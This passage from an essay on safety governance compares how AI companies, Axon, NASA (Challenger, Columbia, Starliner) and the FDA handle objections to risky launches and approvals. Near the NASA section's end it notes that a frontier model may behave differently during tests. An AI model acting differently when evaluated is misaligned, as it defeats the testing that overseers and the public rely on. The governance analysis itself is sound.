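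Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied this to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams take the place of the traders, risk and compliance specialists monitor them, and internal auditors examine the whole system. Schuett argues that assigning the roles would expose risks nobody was covering and help directors oversee management.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make similar proposals in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which borrows from older high-risk industries. They recommend an owner for every major risk, a senior risk officer whose staff can challenge management, internal and external auditors, and a board committee to oversee risk decisions.

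These proposals are better at assigning work than at settling disagreements. Suppose the head of research wants to release an AI system, but the risk officer thinks the biology tests were too easy. Both probably report to the chief executive, who can side with research. Six months later, the auditors may find that the risk officer has lost four such arguments in a row. That would be valuable to know, but all four systems would already be in use.

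The main objection is that everyone in the three lines ultimately works for the same chief executive, who influences their pay, budgets and promotions. Banks have used this arrangement, and in 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

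Supporters reply that internal audit should answer to the board. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors who are independent of senior management could tell directors which safety practices don't work. If the board controls the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of audit, the chief executive cannot easily suppress an unfavorable report.

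This reply works well for audit but less well for approval, because the risk officer who objects before a launch usually still works for the chief executive. It also assumes that the board is independent. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so an auditor who took an objection to the board would still largely be appealing to him.

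A company could solve part of the problem by requiring a board vote whenever the risk officer objects to a release. The officer could then delay a launch without having the final say, and the chief executive would have to defend the decision to a board that had heard the objection. The published governance rules of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI contain no such requirement.

### Axon's ethics board

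Some companies have instead asked outsiders for advice. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included lawyers, technologists and civil-liberties advocates. They could study planned products and publish their views, but Axon did not have to follow their advice.

The arrangement worked well at first. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it, giving up a feature that some police forces might have bought.

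A drone armed with a Taser was a harder case. The board spent more than a year considering a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against it. The minority had a reasonable case, because a stun gun is much less likely than a bullet to kill someone. The majority was not convinced that the benefits justified the risks, such as police using force more readily when they could do it from a distance.

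A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. He imagined installing them in schools and other public places, with a network of surveillance cameras. The plan went far beyond the pilot that the board had rejected, and the board had not had time to study it.

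Members had begged Axon to hold back and now objected in public. On 5 June the company paused the project, and the next day nine members announced their resignations. They accused Axon of "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings. Smith replied that the drone was still an idea, far from a product, and that he had wanted to start a public discussion. This partly defends the announcement, but it doesn't explain why he couldn't wait a few weeks for advice from the board he had created for such questions.

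The board's vote did not stop the project, but the public row that followed apparently did, at least for a while. It is unclear how much credit the board deserves, because many other people also criticised the plan. The board's earlier work probably made its objection more damaging, since Axon could not claim that board members were ignorant of the technology or hostile to the company.

A veto might have stopped the announcement, though a determined chief executive could have tried to change the board's powers. Without a veto, the members' strongest threat was to resign, which they could do only once. Resigning showed the public how serious the dispute was, but it also removed most of the company's independent critics just as it was considering its most controversial product.

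Axon followed the board's recommendation on facial recognition for longer, six years in all. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list. Axon did not need anyone's permission to stop following the recommendation.

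## How NASA weighed engineers' objections against launch schedules

At NASA, the US space agency, engineers can object to a flight, but managers decide whether it goes ahead. Two space shuttle accidents killed 14 astronauts after engineers' warnings did not change managers' plans. NASA then gave some of its technical staff separate funding and a formal say over safety risks. A troubled test flight in 2024 showed that safety decisions still depend heavily on what those staff know and on whether NASA is able to act on their warnings.

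### The night before Challenger's launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Since 1982, NASA had classified the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

Officials checked the shuttle at four levels before each flight. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, and NASA's project managers reviewed it. The programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, was the third level, and the head of space flight, Jesse Moore, was the fourth. Both relied on the levels below them to report problems.

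On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch of the shuttle Challenger the next morning. This alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at the launch site in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, later took testimony from most of the main participants.

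Thiokol recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. He compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the 53°F flight he had seen jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. But a flight at 75°F had also left some soot. Boisjoly thought the colder flight had clearly been worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

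George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. In Mulloy's favor, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and an O-ring had worked at 30°F in two tests, although not in a real joint.

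Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, using a sketch and photographs, but stopped when they realised they were not getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the recommendation against launching, joined three other managers in reversing it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of the launch.

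Lund later explained that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers had good evidence of danger, but nobody could have proved that the joints would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the fatal flight, so such a proof would have been wrong.

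### What the approvers never learned

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, decided not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. Around 11.30 that night, Mulloy called Aldrich about rough seas facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. At five the next morning, Marshall's director heard that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had settled it. He was outside the launch approval chain and did not pass the information on.

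Mulloy defended his silence by arguing that the matter belonged at his level because the launch broke no written rule. That was probably a sincere reading of the procedure, but his silence meant that the people responsible for the procedure could not correct it. In July 1985, after damage to a backup O-ring, NASA had formally restricted further launches. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the restriction or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row.

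Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known that engineers advised against it. His testimony may reflect hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead.

Moore had the formal authority to approve the launch, but a few managers at Marshall and Thiokol effectively made the decision that night. Thiokol had something close to a veto, because Hardy would not launch over its objection. But the company's managers controlled that veto, and the commission concluded that they had reversed the recommendation, against their engineers' views, to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

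### Overruled engineers or accepted warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision to launch Challenger as a result of the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal when nothing terrible follows them. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, was published on the tenth anniversary of the accident and is discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers and managers studied it and judged the risk acceptable, so the next damaged O-ring looked like something they already understood. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed NASA's rules and still made a fatal decision. This makes giving engineers the final say a less obvious remedy than it would be if managers had simply overruled them.

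The commission's own evidence supports much of this. In its chapter on the joint's history, the Rogers Commission described how NASA and Thiokol managers failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class O-ring damage as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies never alerted him to it. Even Boisjoly's charts included the reasons for continuing to fly in normal temperatures, and he had accepted those reasons.

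The two explanations fit different periods. The night before launch, managers overruled their engineers, and a veto for the engineers would probably have saved the crew. It would have done much less in the preceding years, when many of the same engineers agreed to fly with a joint they knew was flawed. That agreement also weakened their case that night, because they had to explain why soot was tolerable at 75°F but alarming at 53°F.

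### Columbia and independent technical authority

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers could not judge the damage from film of the launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of it from military telescopes or satellites, but the agency never obtained any. Managers asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, and foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster. The engineers therefore could not get the pictures without proof of danger, which they needed the pictures to provide. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Without the pictures, nobody had a reason to attempt a rescue, which would have been difficult even with them.

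The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers who relied more on layers of regulation than on the fundamentals of safety. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the weak one that existed before Challenger. The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Board member Stephen Turcotte said the programme "should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported.

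The recommendation, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, gives this authority several powers that would have mattered in 1986. Only the authority, and not a manager in Mulloy's position, could waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so it wouldn't depend on the budget of the programme it was checking.

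NASA's present system is a weaker version of this. The administrator, NASA's most senior official, grants technical authority to three people at headquarters: the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. They delegate it to staff at NASA's centres and on individual programmes. NASA pays these staff from outside programme budgets, so a programme manager cannot cut the pay of someone who objects.

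The programme manager still formally accepts a safety risk, but only after the relevant technical authorities agree that it is acceptable and the people who will bear it consent. Anyone who still thinks the decision is wrong can file a formal dissent. Both sides write down the facts and their positions, and the dispute goes up through management, as far as the administrator if necessary. Technical staff can therefore block a programme manager, but the administrator can overrule them.

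Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel has set out four conditions for technical authority to work: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. Separate funding helps with independence, but it is doubtful whether there are enough resources. Many staff left in 2025, and SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports a projected workforce of about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960.

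### How Starliner came to fly

Starliner is a capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA bought its flights as a service from Boeing, the maker of the 737 MAX airliner, which crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019. SpaceX was already flying crews in its Dragon capsule, but NASA wanted a second provider in case one had to stop flying.

Ten of Starliner's thrusters failed on its first uncrewed test in 2019, and three failed on the second in 2022. Jared Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, wrote in a letter published by NASASpaceflight (2026) that the investigations of these flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained. Tests before the 2019 flight had suggested that the thrusters could exceed their approved temperature limits. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA accepted the risk for the first crewed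 flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

This looks very like the normalisation Vaughan described, with schedule pressure added. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, a planned launch was no more than six months away. Staff were therefore often preparing to launch, which is a bad time to start a long investigation. Some witnesses told investigators that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

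Even a completely independent reviewer can approve a flaw that nobody has shown them, and separate funding could not solve this problem for the technical authorities. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and knew too little about the spacecraft. The system for leaving orbit had lacked the backup that NASA required since early in the design, but SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that nobody identified the flaw until the preparations for the crewed launch.

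### The decision to bring the capsule home empty

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Boeing's Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024 for a mission of one to two weeks. As they approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and Starliner could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether the two astronauts should return in it.

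The Space Review describes the Starliner meetings from the investigators' report, which draws on 66 interviews. People yelled, and one interviewee called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Arguing against the programme's optimistic view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof 38 years earlier. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that people berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted.

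NASA nevertheless announced on 24 August that Starliner would return without its crew. The capsule landed safely in September, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. But another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for steering in one direction, and losing the remaining thruster would have killed anyone on board. The cautious decision was right because the causes of the earlier failures were still uncertain.

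The consequences of not using Starliner for the return were also manageable. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits the space station's managers with keeping Dragon spacesuits on board for emergencies and finding room for two unexpected residents. The astronauts came home in a Dragon the following March. Refusing to launch Starliner in June would have threatened a programme that NASA had supported for more than a decade, whereas refusing to use it in August mostly caused delay and embarrassment. NASA accepted the thruster risk in June and rejected it in August under the same rules on technical authority. The August decision-makers had seen five more failures, which explains part of the difference, but they also had another way to get the crew home.

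In February 2026, NASA acknowledged that it had let its goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions, and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The financial loss was about a hundred times the $2 million threshold for that category, so NASA could have made the declaration in 2024. It didn't, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme at first investigated itself.

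The safety panel also found that because nobody had declared a mishap during the flight, NASA and Boeing staff were unsure who had the authority to decide and who owned the risk. The Starliner flight shows why the Columbia board had wanted independent engineers to decide what counted as an anomaly. If a programme can choose not to classify a failure, it can avoid the scrutiny that would follow.

### The case for an engineers' veto, and its costs

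The Challenger disaster is the strongest argument for letting technical staff stop a launch. The engineers' advice was right, and following it could have meant a delay of only a few hours. In the first call on the afternoon before the launch, before the company settled on 53°F as the minimum launch temperature, Thiokol thought the launch should wait until noon or later the next day.

But engineers can also be wrong, and Boisjoly's evidence was thin. In a hypothetical example, engineers veto 10 of 100 launches, and two of those ten would have ended in disaster. If each veto causes a week's delay, the engineers save two crews and hold up safe launches for a total of eight weeks. That delay is well worth accepting, since the Challenger accident alone grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years. If each objection instead leads to a year of redesign, the programme might not survive,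 and its managers would have a strong reason to appoint engineers who rarely object.

A veto also exposes its holder to pressure. When Thiokol objected, NASA's managers argued with the company until it withdrew its objection, rather than overruling it. An engineer with a veto would face the same pressure from an employer and a customer, so the veto would be of little use unless the engineer's pay and job were protected. The engineer would also need a continuing supply of information, which NASA's Starliner contract failed to ensure.

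Guaranteeing engineers a hearing restricts managers less than giving them a veto. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to send their objection straight to Moore, he would have known about it when he made his decision, and the testimony suggests that the launch would not have gone ahead. Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and then decide otherwise. NASA's formal dissent process follows this principle. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody being willing to dissent, and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked at the end of the 1986 teleconference whether anyone disagreed.

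A hearing would have helped less with Starliner's launch, because NASA knew about the thruster risk and underestimated it. Conditions set in advance may work better in such cases. Isaacman has promised not to fly another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and the propulsion system is fully qualified. That commitment means a long wait for crewed flights. *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) reported in June that even the next uncrewed flight might be a year away.

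AI developers would find such conditions harder to write. Rocket engineers usually know which failures to look for, such as a leaking seal or a dead thruster, and can test a part until it breaks. Testers of a frontier model often don't know what to look for, and the model may behave differently during tests. An engineer with a veto over an AI release would therefore have to use it on weaker evidence than Boisjoly had, and would probably raise more false alarms.

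NASA was also effectively the only customer for the shuttle and for Starliner's first flights, so it could set the standards and refuse to fly. No single customer has that power over an AI company. In 1986, NASA did not have to worry that a less careful rival would launch the same shuttle if it waited, whereas AI companies most often cite that kind of risk when they argue against stopping alone. However, an AI company that already sells an older model can fall back on it, much as NASA could fall back on spare seats on Dragon. OpenAI was in that position when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

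## How the FDA handles disagreement over drug approvals

Unlike NASA, which judges the safety of flights it wants to make, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges drugs made by other organisations. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. FDA officials still disagree with each other, sometimes bitterly, but they have to write down their reasons. Once the agency approves a drug, it publishes much of what they wrote, so outsiders can often see who overruled whom.

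### From the reviewer to the commissioner

A drug company designs, runs and pays for its own trials, then sends the data to the FDA, where doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and other staff review it. Their reviews go to the director of a division, which covers one group of diseases. For the most novel drugs, the reviews also go to an office director in charge of several divisions. One of these directors normally signs the decision.

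Above them are the centre directors, who have usually been career officials. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles most drugs, and a separate centre handles vaccines and gene therapies. The commissioner, whom the president appoints, runs the agency. Congress gave the health secretary the power to approve drugs, and the secretary has delegated it to the commissioner, who has delegated it to the centres. The commissioner could therefore intervene in any decision but has traditionally left approvals to career staff.

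The FDA can consult an advisory committee on difficult cases. Each committee is a panel of outside experts that often includes patient and consumer representatives. The agency relies on more than 30 such committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO. A committee questions the company and the FDA's staff in public and usually votes. The vote does not bind the FDA, which also decides when to hold a meeting and what to ask the committee.

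Staff who disagree with a decision can appeal in writing to each manager above them in turn, up to the centre director. If the consequences for public health could be serious, the director can appoint a special panel. The final appeal is to an agency-wide board led by the chief scientist, which examines only whether the centre followed its procedures and considered the evidence. Borio (2016) described these rules in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* as acting chief scientist. The rules work badly when the centre director is a party to the dispute.

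### How often the agency departs from committee votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which FDA advisory committees voted on drugs or other medical products. The FDA ultimately went against the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three quarters of those disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers.

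The counts in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) complicate this picture of a cautious agency. The FDA was stricter than the advisory committee in 62 cases. Of these, 48 concerned new products, 29 of which later won approval. But on safety measures for products already on sale, such as new warnings, the agency went against the committee in 13 of 27 cases and was more lenient in 12 of those. One reading is that officials mostly avoided changing anything, since they kept new products off the market for longer and left existing ones alone.

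Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 drug meetings from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with an FDA action, 88% matched it. The direction of disagreement over new drugs depended on how long they waited before counting:

| Disagreements over new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
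|---|---|---|
| Committee voted yes, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee voted no, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

A year after advisory committee votes, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, but after several years it looks more lenient, because a company whose drug loses a vote can come back with better data. The median time to approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. So not all of the 20 approvals that followed a no vote were cases of officials ignoring advice. But the agency seldom asked the committee to judge the new data.

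High agreement between the FDA and its advisers doesn't prove that the advisers' votes influenced the agency. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may be predicting what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants. The FDA also holds fewer advisory meetings on drugs than it used to, with the number falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since following one more of them would have lowered the 2025 rate from 43% to 29%.

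### Eteplirsen: a centre director overrules her reviewers

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that mostly affects boys. Patients make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscle needs, so their muscles waste away and they usually die by their thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen for the roughly 13% of patients with a suitable mutation. The main study of eteplirsen had only 12 patients, four of whom took a placebo for the first 24 weeks, and it did not show that the drug helped them walk further.

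Sarepta relied instead on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement used in place of a benefit patients can feel. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on such a measurement is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further studies. In a second study, eteplirsen raised dystrophin, the surrogate Sarepta used, by at most about 0.3% of the normal level.

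Ellis Unger, the office director, thought patients would need about 10% of the normal level to benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, thought even small increases could matter. In April 2016 the advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, and the patient and consumer representatives cast three of the six votes in favour.

Woodcock's best argument was that regulators worry too much about approving a useless drug and too little about rejecting one that works, since the second mistake harms dying patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug has a 20% chance of working. Approval is then worthwhile if the benefit of a drug that works is more than four times the harm of one that doesn't. Two officials can agree on the 20% and still disagree about approval because they weigh the errors differently. But the legal test concerns how likely a measurement is to predict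 a benefit, and the severity of a disease doesn't make a weak measurement more predictive.

She also told the review board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without approval it could not afford to study eteplirsen and its other drugs. That may have been true, but it was not evidence that eteplirsen worked.

Borio's account of the process is unflattering. Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014, and on 4 May 2016, before the reviewers had finished drafting their reviews, she told them that she intended to approve. She wrote in her final memorandum that she had read Unger's, but he did not finish his until two days later. She had apparently seen a draft. By then most of the team had stopped arguing. One reviewer who knew the dystrophin research well said nothing about Woodcock's new arguments because she seemed to have made up her mind.

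Unger appealed. Borio's board found that he had been able to present his views, largely through his own persistence, but feared that Woodcock had discouraged debate among everyone else. It also noticed that, because of a gap in the rules, Unger's scientific arguments had never had a formal review. The only person who might have reviewed them was Woodcock, who had decided the dispute in her own favour. The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science thoroughly or to convene experts who could. Borio herself thought the evidence was inadequate and wanted trials of much higher doses.

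Califf deferred to Woodcock. According to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, he thought a commissioner should overrule a centre director only if the evidence could not support the director's decision. He admitted that Woodcock's remark about Sarepta's finances "troubled" him, but after asking her about it, he concluded that she had based her decision on the science. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. Pink Sheet later reported that he also did not want a political appointee interfering in drug approvals.

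These are respectable reasons, and the last one looks stronger after the events of 2025. But Califf deferred to the more senior of two experts. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Unger's side included the division's reviewers, his office, the statisticians, the clinical pharmacologists and the head of the Office of New Drugs. If Califf could not judge the science himself, he could have asked a neutral panel to do so, as the board suggested.

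In the follow-up study that should have settled the argument, the FDA required Sarepta to test only whether higher doses worked better, not whether the drug slowed the disease (BioPharma Dive, 2025). Sarepta won approval for two similar drugs in 2019 and 2021, again based on increased dystrophin (NeurologyLive, 2026). Both drugs then missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial, but Sarepta still sought full approval (Fierce Biotech, *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*).

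### Aducanumab: the question the committee never got

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because they seemed likely to fail. Further data showed that a high dose had met the goal in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 ten of the 11 members of the FDA's advisory committee voted against the drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, a review of Alzheimer's drugs.

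FDA staff disagreed over whether to approve Aduhelm. The clinical reviewers treated the drug's successful trial as the main evidence. The statisticians thought its failed trial undermined that evidence, and their director, Sylva Collins, recommended against approval (Becker's Hospital Review's *Aduhelm’s journey to approval was riddled with objections*).

In June 2021 the agency approved aducanumab on different grounds. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted this as a surrogate endpoint. Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, agreed that Biogen had not met the standard for full approval, but he saw a relationship between clearing amyloid and patients' results. Lincoln Daily News' *FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer's drug from Biogen* reported that Patrizia Cavazzoni, the centre director,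 thought the two tracked each other "quite convincingly". Several other senior officials agreed with them at a meeting that April, and only Collins disagreed, according to BioPharma Dive.

So no single official overruled everyone else to approve aducanumab. The better criticism is that, as *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains, the FDA never asked the committee members whether clearing amyloid was a good enough surrogate, though it had seven months between their vote and the approval to do so. Three members resigned, some of them complaining that the process had made a mockery of their role.

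*Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* argues that the statistical review, too, contained several mistaken inferences, which later articles and news stories repeated. It also suggests that the statistical and clinical reviewers worked too separately. A second opinion is normally more valuable when it is independent, but here the separation left the officials above the reviewers with two incompatible accounts of the same trials.

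Later evidence partly supports Cavazzoni. In 2022 another drug that clears amyloid, lecanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. This makes amyloid reduction a more plausible surrogate for clinical benefit, but it doesn't prove that aducanumab works. The FDA had given Biogen up to nine years to confirm aducanumab's benefit, but the company abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early.

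### Elevidys: overruled staff and patients' deaths

Elevidys, also from Sarepta, is a gene therapy for Duchenne. A single infusion of a modified virus delivers a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. In May 2023 an advisory committee narrowly supported accelerated approval, although FDA reviewers doubted that the protein predicted a benefit. Peter Marks, who ran the centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled the reviewers in June and approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds.

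That autumn the therapy missed the main goal of its large trial, a score for movement. In June 2024, Marks nevertheless extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk, despite objections from his reviewers and two of his senior managers. He thought the evidence as a whole showed a benefit, citing secondary results such as how quickly boys could stand up. For patients who could not walk, he again relied on the surrogate.

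Secondary results can reflect real benefits, and a movement score may miss changes that matter to a family. But a trial measures many things, and some will look good by chance. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Researchers name a main goal in advance to guard against this, and Marks gave up much of that protection by relying on secondary results.

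In the first half of 2025, two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after taking Elevidys. A third person died after receiving a related Sarepta therapy in a trial. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused at first, agreed a few days later, and soon resumed supplying patients who could walk. In November the agency restricted Elevidys to those patients and added its most serious type of warning. Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that sales were falling by July 2026.

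The reviewers had objected mainly to the weak evidence of benefit, and they may not have foreseen the deaths. But both teenagers belonged to the group that Marks had added in 2024, for whom that evidence was weakest. Approving a treatment with doubtful benefit is harder to justify when it can kill, and a patient cannot undo a gene therapy after the infusion.

Senior officials wanted to approve all three drugs, and the main resistance came from staff below them. Senior officials meet patients' families and hear from Congress, while reviewers mostly work with the data. Woodcock's staff also attended several meetings with families at her direction, and one reviewer called the meetings "intimidating". Neither perspective is wrong, but anyone relying on a senior official as a second check should expect that official to lean towards approval when patients are desperate.

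### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary became commissioner in 2025 and promised "radical transparency". Yet the FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings that year, down from 38 the year before, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). Lawrence's count is higher than Jefferies's, probably because it also includes meetings that did not vote on particular drugs.

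George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, wanted to stop asking committees about individual drugs. He argued that the meetings took too much work and had become redundant because the agency had begun publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied convincingly in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that a letter explains a decision the FDA has already made, while a meeting invites advice before it decides.

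The FDA's drug centre had five directors in 2025. One of them, Richard Pazdur, left in December after less than a month in the job, believing that political leaders had breached the barrier between politics and science. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new committee members, a task career staff used to handle. If they are right, a favourable committee vote will be weaker evidence than before.

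Makary also introduced national priority vouchers for drugs that served the administration's goals, such as lower prices. The FDA promised to review these drugs in one or two months, compared with its usual target of ten months to a year, and a council of senior officials would decide the outcome. Bringing several offices together could prevent the kind of split that troubled the aducanumab review. But RAPS reported that Stein, by then a former official, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Reviewers with little time have to rely on the company's summary, and the council has little besides their hurried work on which to base its vote.

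The vouchers also caused a dispute over who could legally sign an approval. A council can vote, but an official with delegated authority has to sign, and that official is normally part of the chain that reviewed the drug. According to press reports in early 2026, senior officials refused to sign because they doubted the arrangement was lawful. The signature matters because it identifies who must defend a decision that council members could otherwise attribute to one another.

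The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers when Makary left in May 2026 and has issued none since, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The health department maintains that the pilot continues. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported on 12 November that the agency had quietly shelved the programme and seemed to have stopped publishing rejection letters. If it has stopped publishing them, it has lost the substitute that Tidmarsh offered for public meetings. The meetings have resumed after a nine-month gap, though BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* describes only a limited return.

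The agency named permanent heads for three of its centres in September, and in November a Senate committee scheduled a vote on a new commissioner (RAPS's *This Week*). Who fills these posts may matter more than any written procedure, because most of the changes since 2025 came from the agency's leaders rather than from new laws.

### What published dissent makes possible

Anyone can read Unger's case against eteplirsen and check it against what happened next. He warned that approval would set a precedent for accepting tiny changes in a surrogate, and Sarepta's next two approvals suggest he was right. Congressional staff could investigate aducanumab partly because the FDA had released its internal reviews. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) cited both the advisory committee's vote and the statisticians' concerns in their joint staff report. Publication also let outside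 researchers criticise the statisticians, so it doesn't automatically favour whoever objected.

Outsiders can check much less about private decisions on AI. Zhang and Daval counted how often the FDA followed its advisory committees, but nobody outside OpenAI can count how often Sam Altman follows his Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the internal criticism its board receives. Both companies could reasonably object that the details might help someone build a weapon. The FDA faces a similar problem with trade secrets and removes them before publishing. An AI company could remove dangerous details in the same way and still reveal whether its advisers supported a release, who overruled them and why.

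However, publication usually comes after approval, too late to protect the first patients, and it leaves out what Woodcock's reviewers kept to themselves once they had given up. Unger could speak freely partly because he was a senior civil servant with strong job protection, which a tester at an AI company does not have.

### Where drug trials differ from AI tests

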